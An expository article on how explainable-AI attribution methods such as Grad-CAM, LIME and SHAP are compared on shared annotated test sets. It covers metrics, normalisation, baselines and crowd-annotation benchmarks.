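# Comparing explainable AI methods on one annotated test set with a common metric

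## What explanation methods produce and what a shared test holds fixed

Explainable AI research aims to make the behaviour of trained models understandable to people. Neural networks compute their outputs from millions or billions of learned numbers, and people can't work out why a particular photograph was classified as "dog" by inspecting those numbers. An explanation method is an algorithm that takes a trained model and one input and returns an account of what led to the output. For images, the account is usually a heatmap (also called a saliency map or an attribution map), which shows an importance score for every pixel or patch.

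Two methods can return very different heatmaps for the same output. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, explained a network's "dog" output for a photograph of a dog and a cat. An older method, Guided Backpropagation, produced a finely detailed map that looks almost the same as its map for "cat". Their own method, Grad-CAM, produced a blurry patch over the dog alone. Someone deciding whether to rely on the network must then decide which map to believe. Selvaraju and colleagues favour Grad-CAM because its map separates the dog from the cat, which seems reasonable, but its map lacks the fine detail of the other, and neither map establishes what the network used.

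Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a study by Krishna and colleagues that ran six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means both methods put the features in the same order of importance and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

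### Four kinds of explanation

Gradient-based methods use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a quantity inside the model changed slightly. Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer of an image network, a stack of small grids that each respond to some visual pattern. It averages the gradient of the "dog" score over each grid and uses that average as the grid's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the grids have 14 by 14 cells, so the resulting map is blurry when enlarged to cover the whole photograph.

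Perturbation-based methods change the input and record how the output changes. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to the model's internals. LIME cuts an image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them and runs the model on each altered version. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the versions closest to the original. The patches with the largest coefficients form the explanation.

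Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based the SHAP method on them. SHAP assigns each feature its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. Suppose a credit model's output is 0.1 without any information, 0.3 with income alone, 0.5 with debt alone and 0.9 with both. Adding income raises the output by 0.2 if it comes before debt and by 0.4 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 0.3. The value for debt is 0.5, and the two values sum to the full rise of 0.8. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP substitutes typical values from other data, and the results depend on how it does so. Lundberg and Lee also proved that LIME's regression yields Shapley values under one particular weighting of the altered inputs.

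Explanation by example returns items from the training data. The simplest version shows the nearest neighbours, the training images that the model represents most similarly to the new one. Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to the prediction. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested them, among other techniques, in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*. Neither nearest neighbours nor influence functions mark a region of the input, so a comparison that includes them needs a metric other than overlap with a marked region.

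### The conditions of a fair comparison

A fair comparison keeps six things the same for every method:

- the trained model;
- the inputs;
- the annotation, which is the reference answer stored with each input, such as an outline that a person drew around the dog;
- the formula that turns an explanation into a score;
- the tuning budget, or how much effort goes into finding good settings for each method;
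- the baseline, a trivial competitor such as a random heatmap that every method ought to beat.

If one of these varies along with the method, a difference in scores has two possible causes and the experiment cannot separate them.

In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) found a confound of this sort in common practice. They joined four photographs into a two-by-two grid and measured what share of each heatmap's positive importance fell on the correct quarter. The baseline is 0.25, the score of a map that spreads importance evenly. Researchers usually apply Grad-CAM to the network's final convolutional layer, and apply Integrated Gradients, a method that sums gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, to the input pixels. Compared this way, Grad-CAM scores far higher, because Integrated Gradients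 puts importance outside the correct quarter nearly as readily as inside it. But Grad-CAM is then explaining only the last part of the network, which is easier. When Rao and colleagues ran both methods on the final layer, Integrated Gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM.

For someone choosing between two finished tools, the customary layer can reasonably count as part of the method, since it is what a user gets by default. But a ranking made this way does not show that Grad-CAM's way of computing importance is better, which is how readers tend to interpret it. To support that conclusion, a test has to apply both methods to the same part of the same model.

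Tuning causes similar trouble and is easier to overlook. Wang and colleagues raised one setting of an influence-function method from 0.0001 to 0.01, and the method's score tripled. They note that existing benchmarks of these methods largely keep the settings from the papers that proposed them, although the best settings vary by dataset and model. Rao and colleagues found the same problem with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes importance backwards through the network layer by layer. It beat every rival in one configuration and localised poorly in another. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) report in *SAM* that even a new random seed can change a heatmap, and that average scores over a dataset hide this instability.

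An otherwise careful study can tune some methods more than others. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) automatically tuned its proposed method and LIME for 200 rounds each against the known answer, while it ran several gradient-based methods with default settings. Some of those methods have little to tune, so the advantage may be small, but a reader cannot work out its size from the final scores.

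The same study uses the Sobel and Laplace filters as baselines. These are standard image-processing operations that detect edges without using the model. They are a good choice because some published heatmaps look very much like the output of an edge detector. If a method cannot outscore an edge filter, its score is no evidence that its heatmaps depend on the model.

### Why example images do not settle the matter

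Many papers support their explanation method with only a few convincing heatmaps. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples for the reader to inspect, while 58% reported a quantitative evaluation and 22% a user study. The share with a quantitative evaluation rose slightly over the period, but many of these papers measured only one property of their explanations, often agreement with what people already believed.

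Example images don't work as a comparison because each paper shows its own pictures, often from its own model, which breaks two of the six conditions. The choice of images can also mislead readers. Rao and colleagues sorted thousands of heatmaps from best to worst and found that every method did badly on some inputs. RISE, a perturbation method, localised well on about half the images and gave noisy maps on the rest, so a paper could present it as a success or a failure depending on which half the examples came from.

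Even with a representative sample, heatmaps are hard to judge by appearance. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out that a strange heatmap can come from a sound method applied to a flawed model or from a flawed method applied to a sound one. A sensible-looking heatmap is also ambiguous, because a flawed method can produce one for a flawed model. A viewer who goes by looks alone reaches the right verdict only when the model and method are both sound. They sort metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups and conclude that the field still has no standard protocol for choosing among them.

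### Plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness

There are so many metrics partly because "a good explanation" can mean at least three things. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches the evidence people consider relevant. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model used. Usefulness is how much better a user does a task with the explanation than without it.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like. It therefore classified a husky in snow as a wolf, and LIME's explanation highlighted the snow.

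Suppose a shared test included this photograph, with the animal's outline as the annotation. The faithful heatmap highlights the snow, so it would barely overlap the outline and would score near zero. A heatmap covering the husky's face would score well, even though it would completely misdescribe the model.

The explanations with poor overlap nonetheless helped people. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study is small and had no comparison group, so a second look at the same pictures may explain some of the change. The classifier was also deliberately bad, so an explanation that lowered trust in every model,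 good or bad, would have done equally well on the trust question. The increase in mentions of snow is harder to dismiss, because the students had to identify a specific fault.

The separation of plausibility from faithfulness owes much to Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). The terms are older, but Jacovi and Goldberg argued that researchers kept conflating the two and should test them separately. In their view, human annotations cannot test faithfulness because they reflect what people think the model should do, and success at a user's task cannot test it either. In their example, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how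 the model reached its output.

Dembinsky and colleagues' rule against human annotations still allows annotations that do not rest on human opinion. The online catalogue of metrics from DFKI, the German research centre where they work, distinguishes annotations by their origin. Agreement with an annotation is evidence of faithfulness if the dataset's designers made one known feature determine the correct label, and evidence of plausibility if people marked what seemed relevant to them. Inferring faithfulness still assumes that an accurate model relies on the planted feature, but according to the catalogue, some artificial datasets contain more than one valid way to determine the label.

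The catalogue also repeats a recommendation to score only predictions that are correct and confident, so that an explanation is not scored lower for the model's mistake. This rule would exclude the husky in the snow, which was misclassified, but Jacovi and Goldberg insist that a method should be able to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. The rule would also leave the underlying problem in place, because a wolf in snow that the model labelled correctly and confidently would stay in the test with a heatmap on the snow and an outline around the wolf.

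*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, since nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and indirect tests can lead to different conclusions on different tasks and models.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposes classifying evaluations by who takes part and what they do. The level that requires the fewest resources, called functionally grounded evaluation, has no human participants and uses a formula as a proxy for explanation quality. Scoring heatmaps against stored annotations is functionally grounded even when people drew the annotations, because nobody uses the explanations to do a task.

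At the human-grounded level, people work on a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations or, in forward simulation, use an input and an explanation to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Lay participants can do these tasks, so the studies are larger and cheaper than studies with specialists. The husky experiment is a human-grounded study.

Application-grounded evaluation gives explanations to their intended users during real work, such as doctors making diagnoses, and measures whether the users do that work better. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the improvement with how much explanations written by other people help with the same task, which is a demanding baseline. They regard success as strong evidence because it tests the system's intended purpose. This kind of evaluation is also slow and expensive. Of the user studies that Nauta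 and colleagues counted, 23% involved domain experts, or about one in twenty of the 312 papers.

Doshi-Velez and Kim did not intend the cheaper levels to replace the expensive one. They thought formulas were most appropriate for kinds of explanation that experiments with people had already validated, and they listed as an open problem which formulas are the best proxies for which real tasks. To study this problem, they proposed a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in each cell, so that researchers could learn what makes a method suit a task. They acknowledged that the table would be expensive to fill because every cell requires an experiment in a real application.

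## How an explanation is scored against an annotation

A heatmap for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 50,000 importance scores, while the annotation is usually an outline or a box. To compare the two, researchers put every heatmap on the same scale, choose a threshold if the metric needs a definite region, and compute the metric for each image. They then average the results over the test images and report a confidence interval. The scaling and thresholding can change which method scores highest.

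### Preparing the heatmap

Many methods return three scores per pixel, one for each colour channel, whereas an annotation has one value per pixel, so the three scores must be merged. Researchers have no agreed way of doing this. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, tried ten ways and reported each method's results with whichever gave it the best scores. This treats the methods equally but makes the scores optimistic, because a user without annotations cannot tell which of the ten to pick.

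Raw scores also differ widely from image to image, so they need normalising. Two formulas are common, where h is a pixel's raw score and max(h) and min(h) are the highest and lowest scores in the map:

Max normalisation: h / max(h)

Min-max normalisation: (h − min(h)) / (max(h) − min(h))

Max normalisation and min-max normalisation give different results when a map contains negative scores. Suppose the scores run from −0.1 to 0.4 and most of the background is at 0. Max normalisation leaves the background at 0, while min-max normalisation raises it to 0.2. If one pixel has a score of −0.4, min-max normalisation raises the background to 0.5, and a threshold of 0.5 then selects almost the whole image.

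Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, found that such maps are not rare and that the choice of normalisation formula can reverse a ranking. They compared class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM, with Hide-and-Seek, which takes the same kind of map from a network trained on images with random patches erased. The score was the percentage of bird photographs on which a box around the highlighted region matched the annotated box closely enough. CAM led by 61.1 to 60.6 with min-max normalisation, but Hide-and-Seek led by 65.4 to 62.4 with max normalisation of the same networks' raw maps.

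A metric that compares regions also needs a threshold, and the pixels that reach it form the explanation's region. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, found that earlier papers had used thresholds of 0.2 or 0.15, values from a grid search, or values they never stated. The best threshold varied greatly with the dataset and the network, so a fixed one favours any method whose scores suit it. Hide-and-Seek's maps spread over more of the object than CAM's and so look better at a fixed threshold, but its boxes were not necessarily better when each method used its own best threshold.

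Tuning the threshold for each method removes that advantage, provided the tuning uses separate images. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) tuned its thresholds on held-out images. For one metric, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, chose thresholds using the same 150 images they scored, which probably made the scores slightly too high.

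### The formulas for images

In the formulas below, h(i) is the normalised score of pixel i, G is the set of annotated pixels, |G| is the number of pixels in G, and N is the number of pixels in the image.

The pointing game uses only the highest-scoring pixel. If that pixel lies inside the annotation, the image counts as a hit, and otherwise it counts as a miss:

Pointing game accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

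*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* introduced this test and widened every annotation by 15 pixels, because CAM's maps were only 7 cells across on their shorter side, which made their highest point imprecise. The test needs no threshold, and an explanation does not score higher for covering more of the object.

Intersection over union (IoU) compares two regions. If S is the set of pixels that reach the threshold, then:

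IoU = |S ∩ G| / |S ∪ G|

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels in both the explanation's highlighted region and the annotated region, divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. In *Saliency-Bench*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) use the average IoU over images, along with the pointing game, to score explanations on eight datasets that they converted to a single format.

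Some studies add a second threshold and count an image as a success if its IoU reaches 0.5. This discards a lot of information, since IoUs of 0.499 and 0.01 both count as failures. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) cites a method with an IoU of only 73.12% on bird photographs, even though its success rate of 98.45% suggests that the problem is solved.

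Mean absolute error, which Zhang and colleagues list among the existing measures of agreement, treats the annotation as an ideal heatmap. With g(i) equal to 1 inside the annotation and 0 outside it:

Mean absolute error = (1/N) × the sum of |h(i) − g(i)| over all pixels

A lower error is better. An empty heatmap has an error equal to the annotated share of the image, so if the object fills 5% of the photograph, a map that highlights nothing has an error of 0.05, which seems good.

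Arras and colleagues proposed two metrics that avoid a threshold. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total score that falls inside the annotation:

Mass accuracy = sum of h(i) over G / sum of h(i) over all pixels

Relevance rank accuracy takes the K highest-scoring pixels, where K is the size of the annotation, and measures what share of them lie inside it. If T is that set of K pixels:

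Rank accuracy = |T ∩ G| / |G|

Normalisation can change every metric here except the pointing game and rank accuracy, which depend only on how the pixels rank by score. Dividing every score by the same number does not change mass accuracy, but subtracting the minimum can.

### The formulas for text

For text, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *ERASER* (2019) is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that justify each label. Some methods select a definite set of tokens, and for these it uses precision, the share of selected tokens that people marked, and recall, the share of marked tokens that the method selected. The F1 score combines them:

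Token-level F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a single example, F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two always agree about which explanation is better.

Methods that give every token a score do not have to commit to a selection. Average precision lowers the threshold step by step, from the highest score to the lowest, and records precision and recall at each step:

Average precision = sum over steps of precision × (increase in recall since the previous step)

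The metric scores a method higher for ranking marked tokens above unmarked ones. Choe and colleagues apply the same formula to pixels, to avoid favouring any one threshold.

### Ten pixels, two heatmaps

A small example shows how much the score depends on the formula. An image has ten pixels in a row, and the annotation covers pixels 4 to 7. The values in both heatmaps already range from 0 to 1.

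| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heatmap A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Heatmap B | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Heatmap A highlights one pixel of the object and almost nothing else. Heatmap B covers the whole object but extends past it on both sides, and its two highest scores are outside the object. The last two rows treat the pixels as ten words.

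| Metric | Heatmap A | Heatmap B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit | miss | A |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 1 / 1.3 = 0.77 | 3.2 / 5.1 = 0.63 | A |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 1 / 4 = 0.25 | 2 / 4 = 0.50 | B |
| IoU, threshold 0.5 | 1 / 4 = 0.25 | 4 / 6 = 0.67 | B |
| IoU, threshold 0.85 | 1 / 4 = 0.25 | 0 / 6 = 0 | A |
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 3.3 / 10 = 0.33 | 2.7 / 10 = 0.27 | B |
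| Token-level F1, threshold 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 | B |
| Average precision | 0.55 | 0.67 | B |

Each row applies the same formula to both heatmaps, so each comparison is fair in the narrow sense, but the winner changes from row to row. Even IoU alone gives different winners at different thresholds, because at 0.85 the only pixels of heatmap B that remain are the two that spill outside the annotation. A common metric makes scores comparable, but what counts as a good explanation depends on which metric is chosen.

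Which heatmap should score higher depends on what the model did. If the network recognised the object from one distinctive part, heatmap A is close to the truth, and IoU penalises it for leaving out pixels that the network ignored. Arras and colleagues make this objection to IoU and argue that it doesn't apply to their own two metrics. They are right about mass accuracy, but the objection applies to rank accuracy more than they suggest. A perfect rank accuracy score requires every annotated pixel to outrank every pixel outside the annotation, and heatmap A gets only 0.25.

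The same reversal happens with real methods. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* proposed a method in two versions. The contrastive version subtracts the evidence for "not an elephant" from the evidence for "elephant", which leaves mainly the most distinctive part of the animal. With one network, it scored 85.1% on the pointing game, compared with 79.3% for the plain version. When the task was to draw a box around the whole object, on a different set of photographs, the contrastive version failed on 57.0% of images and the plain version on 38.7%.

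### From one image to a test set

Researchers usually average the scores over all images, or average within each class first and then across classes so that common classes do not dominate. The average needs a confidence interval, because a different sample of images would give a different result. For instance, if a method scores a hit in the pointing game on 80 of 100 images, the 95% interval runs from roughly 72% to 88%, and another method at 84% is not clearly better.

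The bootstrap gives such an interval for any metric. From a test set of n images, the researcher draws n at random with replacement and recalculates the average. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images via self-supervised learning* describes this procedure for a medical classifier's accuracy, and *Comparison of clinical geneticist and computer visual attention in assessing genetic conditions* uses bootstrapping to estimate the spread of IoU. For comparing two explanation methods, bootstrapping the difference between their scores is better than checking whether separate intervals overlap, because both methods explain the same images, and an image that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

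This kind of interval covers only variation from the choice of test examples. It leaves out variation from random seeds, tuning and the annotators' habits. A plus-or-minus figure can also measure something else. For example, *RISE* (2018), which introduced the perturbation method of that name, reports one score as 0.7267 ± 0.0006, but the 0.0006 reflects three runs with different random masks and does not show how much the score would change with new images.

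### What a score has to beat

A score of 0.5 means little without a baseline on the same data. The simplest baseline is a random map, whose average precision is roughly the share of the input that people marked. That share varies enormously. In *ERASER*, a random map scored 0.014 on long articles about medical trials and 0.594 on short common-sense questions. LIME scored 0.544 on those questions, which is worse than chance. On a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME scored 0.073 and a gradient method scored 0.072, both slightly below the random map's 0.074.

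Chance is too weak a baseline for photographs, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* found that always pointing at the centre scored 69.5% in the pointing game on the everyday photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1% with one of the networks. On COCO, a dataset of more crowded scenes, pointing at the centre scored only 27.7%, so the same hit rate would mean much more there. Choe and colleagues used a round blob at the centre of the image as their baseline. On one dataset, its average precision was 46.7 out of 100, compared with 44.9 for a version of SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

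A detector trained without access to the classifier is a harder baseline to beat. Choe and colleagues trained one to find objects, using 25 annotated images per class, and it reached an average precision of 66.4, against 60.5 for CAM. On bird photographs, with about five annotated images per class, it scored 85.0, against 70.8 for CAM. Like an edge filter, the detector can score well without containing any information about the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues included a baseline of this kind, a ready-made network that highlights the most eye-catching object in a picture.

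Agreement between annotators gives a rough idea of how high a score can reasonably go. In *ERASER*, individual annotators' F1 against the majority averaged 0.62 for the questions about Wikipedia passages. For a set of factual claims, agreement with the existing annotations was 0.87, though that figure comes from only 24 documents. A method with an F1 of 0.6 would be about as good as a person on the Wikipedia questions but much worse than one on the claims. Many annotations are also incomplete because annotators often stopped once they had marked enough text to justify the label, so a method loses points if it selects a different but equally good sentence.

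### Explanations that are not heatmaps

All these formulas require a score for every pixel or token, or at least a marked region. Explanations in other forms need converting, so the test also measures the conversion.

Even a map can need processing before it is scored. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) describes a method that finds the small area of an image that best preserves the model's output. Each pixel in the resulting mask is either in or out, so the mask has no single highest point to use in the pointing game. The study therefore ran the method four times, for areas of 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the image, added up the four masks and blurred the total. For COCO, where objects are smaller, it used smaller areas. The hit rate therefore depends on the chosen areas and the blur as well as the method.

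Rules lose more information when they are converted to feature scores. Suppose a credit model's explanation is "approve if income is above 40,000 and there are no missed payments". A converter can mark income and missed payments as important, but it drops the 40,000 cut-off and the "and", and the rule doesn't determine which feature should get the higher score.

Explanations by example don't mark a region, so there is no natural way to convert them into a form that can be scored against an annotation. Nguyen and colleagues tested both nearest neighbours and heatmaps in their experiments with people, but calculated the pointing game and IoU only for the heatmaps.

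For explanations written as sentences, the DFKI catalogue lists BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that a generated sentence shares with a reference sentence. A correct explanation in different words can score badly on both, and a BLEU score cannot be converted to an IoU. *ERASER* avoided the problem by leaving out sentence explanations, although two of its datasets include explanations that people wrote in their own words. A common metric can therefore rank only the methods whose output fits it.

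### Tests that need no annotation

Deletion and insertion tests score a heatmap by how the model's output changes as pixels are removed or added, rather than against an annotation. *RISE* introduced them in this form to avoid penalising faithful heatmaps that fall outside the annotated outline, as with the husky in the snow.

The deletion test removes pixels from the image, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and records the model's probability for its original label after each step. If the highest-ranked pixels mattered to the prediction, the probability drops quickly and the area under the probability curve is small. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area indicates a good heatmap.

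*ERASER* adapted the idea to text with two formulas, where p is the model's probability for its original label:

Comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the selected tokens)

Sufficiency = p(full text) − p(selected tokens alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The basic version selects as many tokens as people marked on average in that dataset, so the test still depends partly on human annotation.

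Scores from different papers may not be comparable even when they share a name. For example, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) applies deletion to language models, removing 5% of the tokens at a time. It records how often the model's answer flips instead of how far the answer's probability falls, so in that paper a larger area under the deletion curve is better.

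The main objection is that the altered inputs are unlike anything the model was trained on, and the model may react to the unfamiliar look of a photograph with thousands of grey pixels. *RISE* already gave the example of an oval patch on a plain background, which a classifier may take for a balloon. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) argues that the test therefore cannot show whether accuracy dropped because information was lost or because the input was unfamiliar. Its solution, ROAR, removes the supposedly important pixels from all the training images as well and trains a new model on the altered images. If accuracy still falls, the pixels probably did carry information. But Arras and colleagues object that the new model is not the one whose output needed explaining.

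Results also depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran the deletion test on more than 15 methods and found that the methods' ranking changed with the replacement, such as black, the average colour or random noise. They proved that this happens even in a model whose output is a weighted sum of its pixel values. Setting a pixel to zero reduces the output by the pixel's weight times its value, so the best heatmap ranks pixels by that product. Adding noise changes the output by the weight times the noise, whatever the pixel's value was, so the best heatmap for the same model ranks pixels by weight alone.

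Insertion rankings were steadier, but worryingly, this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data. Picard and colleagues suggest that heatmaps score well mostly by quickly making the image look normal again. None of the existing fillings they tried removed information well while keeping the image realistic, so they designed one for each model that improves on this trade-off.

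Trivial maps are a useful check here too. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, made a heatmap that was 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. It did about as well as real methods on Average Drop, a popular metric that dims the image according to the heatmap and measures how much the model's probability falls. It did badly on ROAD, a deletion test that blends removed pixels into their surroundings and compares removing the most important pixels first with removing the least important first. In a similar test on chest X-rays, *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* found that a random mask scored 0.683 and Grad-CAM scored 0.594.

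Deletion and insertion are still commonly used despite these problems. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) ranks methods by their insertion score minus their deletion score. It repeats the evaluation with a second way of altering the images because the results are known to be sensitive to such settings.

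## Comparisons against annotations of everyday images and texts

Almost anyone can mark the evidence in a photograph of a cat or in a film review, so researchers can collect these annotations cheaply and in large numbers, whereas only specialists can annotate medical images. An explanation's agreement with annotations of everyday material measures its plausibility.

### Ten people's marks in one graded mask

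In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, Mohseni and Ragan (2018) had ten people mark 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Each person used a stylus on a tablet to draw around the area most important for recognising the object. For text, two electrical engineers and two physicians highlighted the words that indicated the topic of newsgroup posts about electronics and medicine.

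Mohseni and Ragan then scored LIME's explanations of an image classifier against the marked photographs. Precision was 0.39 and recall was 0.58, so most of the area LIME highlighted lay outside the area people had marked. They tested no other method or baseline, so these scores are hard to judge.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* (Mohseni, Block and Ragan, 2021) is the larger version, published three years later. It covers 1,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC (50 for each of 20 classes), 100 from ImageNet, 200 newsgroup posts and 200 film reviews. Ten workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, annotated each item. They circled the areas that explained the object in a photograph, or selected the words and phrases that made a review positive or negative. Each batch opened with the same two items as an attention check.

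The ten sets of marks are then combined into one graded mask, in which a pixel's value rises with the number of people who selected it. If nine workers circle a cat's face and three include its tail, the face counts for about three times as much as the tail. A plain outline of the cat gives every part the same value, so it doesn't reflect the workers' tendency to pick out the faces of living things.

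For photographs, Mohseni and colleagues also set every pixel outside the object's exact outline to zero, so that imprecise drawing would not add background to the mask. They did not trim the text annotations.

### How the scores compare with people's ratings

To test the benchmark, Mohseni and colleagues used Grad-CAM to explain the outputs of VGG-19, a standard image network, on 100 PASCAL VOC photographs of cats and dogs. They scored each heatmap against both the graded mask and the plain outline, using one minus the mean absolute error. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.896. Some of that agreement is due to how the masks were made, because after trimming both are zero everywhere outside the object, so highlighting the background lowers a heatmap's score by the same amount against either.

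A separate group of 200 crowd workers rated the heatmaps from 1 to 10 for how well the AI was explaining the object. Each worker rated ten heatmaps after four practice items. The ratings correlated more strongly with the graded-mask scores (0.428) than with the outline scores (0.268). Squaring these correlations shows that the graded-mask scores account for only about 18% of the variation in ratings, and the outline scores for about 7%.

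The correlation of 0.268 for the outline scores may be a misprint. The line fitted to those scores has an intercept of 0.268 and a slope of 0.313, and in the study's other two comparisons of this kind the slope equals the correlation. The smaller correlation also has the smaller p-value, which is impossible if both come from the same images. If the true figure were 0.313, the graded mask would still have the higher correlation, but by a smaller margin.

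Neither the annotators nor the raters knew what the network had used, so the 0.428 measures how far two groups of lay people agree about what a good explanation of "cat" looks like.

When Mohseni and colleagues repeated the study with LIME on the same photographs and network, raters marked LIME lower than Grad-CAM, and the scores did not account for the difference. They suspect that appearance matters, because LIME highlights blocky patches while Grad-CAM produces a smooth heatmap. This seems likely, but to isolate the effect they would have had to draw the same explanation in both styles.

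Raters were also more forgiving of highlighted background than of missed parts of the object. Mohseni and colleagues compared heatmaps that mostly spilled into the background with heatmaps that mostly left out parts of the object, and ratings fell more steeply as the error grew in the second group (a slope of −0.306, against −0.121). But the two groups contained different photographs, and several in the first group showed small objects, where Grad-CAM's coarse grid can hardly avoid covering some background. Raters may have been more lenient for that reason.

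No rater gave any heatmap less than 3, even though some heatmaps scored below 0.3 against both masks. These low-scoring heatmaps highlighted only one animal in photographs that showed several. Mohseni and colleagues suggest that the raters may not have been paying attention, but the ratings may have been reasonable, since a network can correctly label a photograph "cat" based on just one of the cats in it.

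### When a model really uses the background

Trimming the masks to the object makes highlighted background always count as an error, even when the network relied on it. For example, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier that recognised horses accurately in PASCAL VOC 2007. Heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the lower left corner of some photographs, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the "horse" output, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

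A faithful heatmap would score badly against a trimmed mask here, as it would for the husky in the snow. Ribeiro and colleagues built the husky classifier to fail, but this fault arose by accident in a widely used dataset and went unnoticed for years. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that even a modern deep neural network partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding added at the edges of their pictures.

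Trimming can also remove marks that annotators made on purpose. Someone who circles the rails under a train may well consider them evidence that it is a train, but the finished mask omits them as if they had been circled by mistake.

Mohseni and colleagues state that they assume the explanations are faithful and do not intend the benchmark to test this. The assumption makes sense for checking a model, because if a faithful heatmap misses the cat, the network is probably using something else. It makes much less sense for comparing explanation methods. If LIME and Grad-CAM highlight different regions for the same output of the same network, at least one of them is leaving something out or adding something, and the mask cannot be used to tell which.

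### Annotate once, score every method

The main argument for annotated test sets is that researchers can reuse them. Mohseni and Ragan distinguish between asking people to review finished explanations and asking them to mark the input before seeing any. A review applies only to the explanations reviewed, so each new method needs another study. Marks made beforehand do not depend on any method, so researchers can also use them to score methods developed later. Mohseni and colleagues add that developing a system usually takes many rounds of testing, and that repeated user studies need new participants because people cannot unlearn what they have seen.

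Their pay rates give a rough idea of the saving. Workers received $0.40 for a batch of ten photographs plus the two check items, so ten sets of marks for each of 100 photographs cost about $40. Rating one method on 100 photographs also cost $40, since the 200 raters received $0.20 each. On wages alone, annotation is therefore cheaper once a second method is tested. This leaves out the time researchers spent drawing exact outlines. The amounts are small anyway with crowd workers, and the greater benefit is probably that different research groups can score their methods against the same marks.

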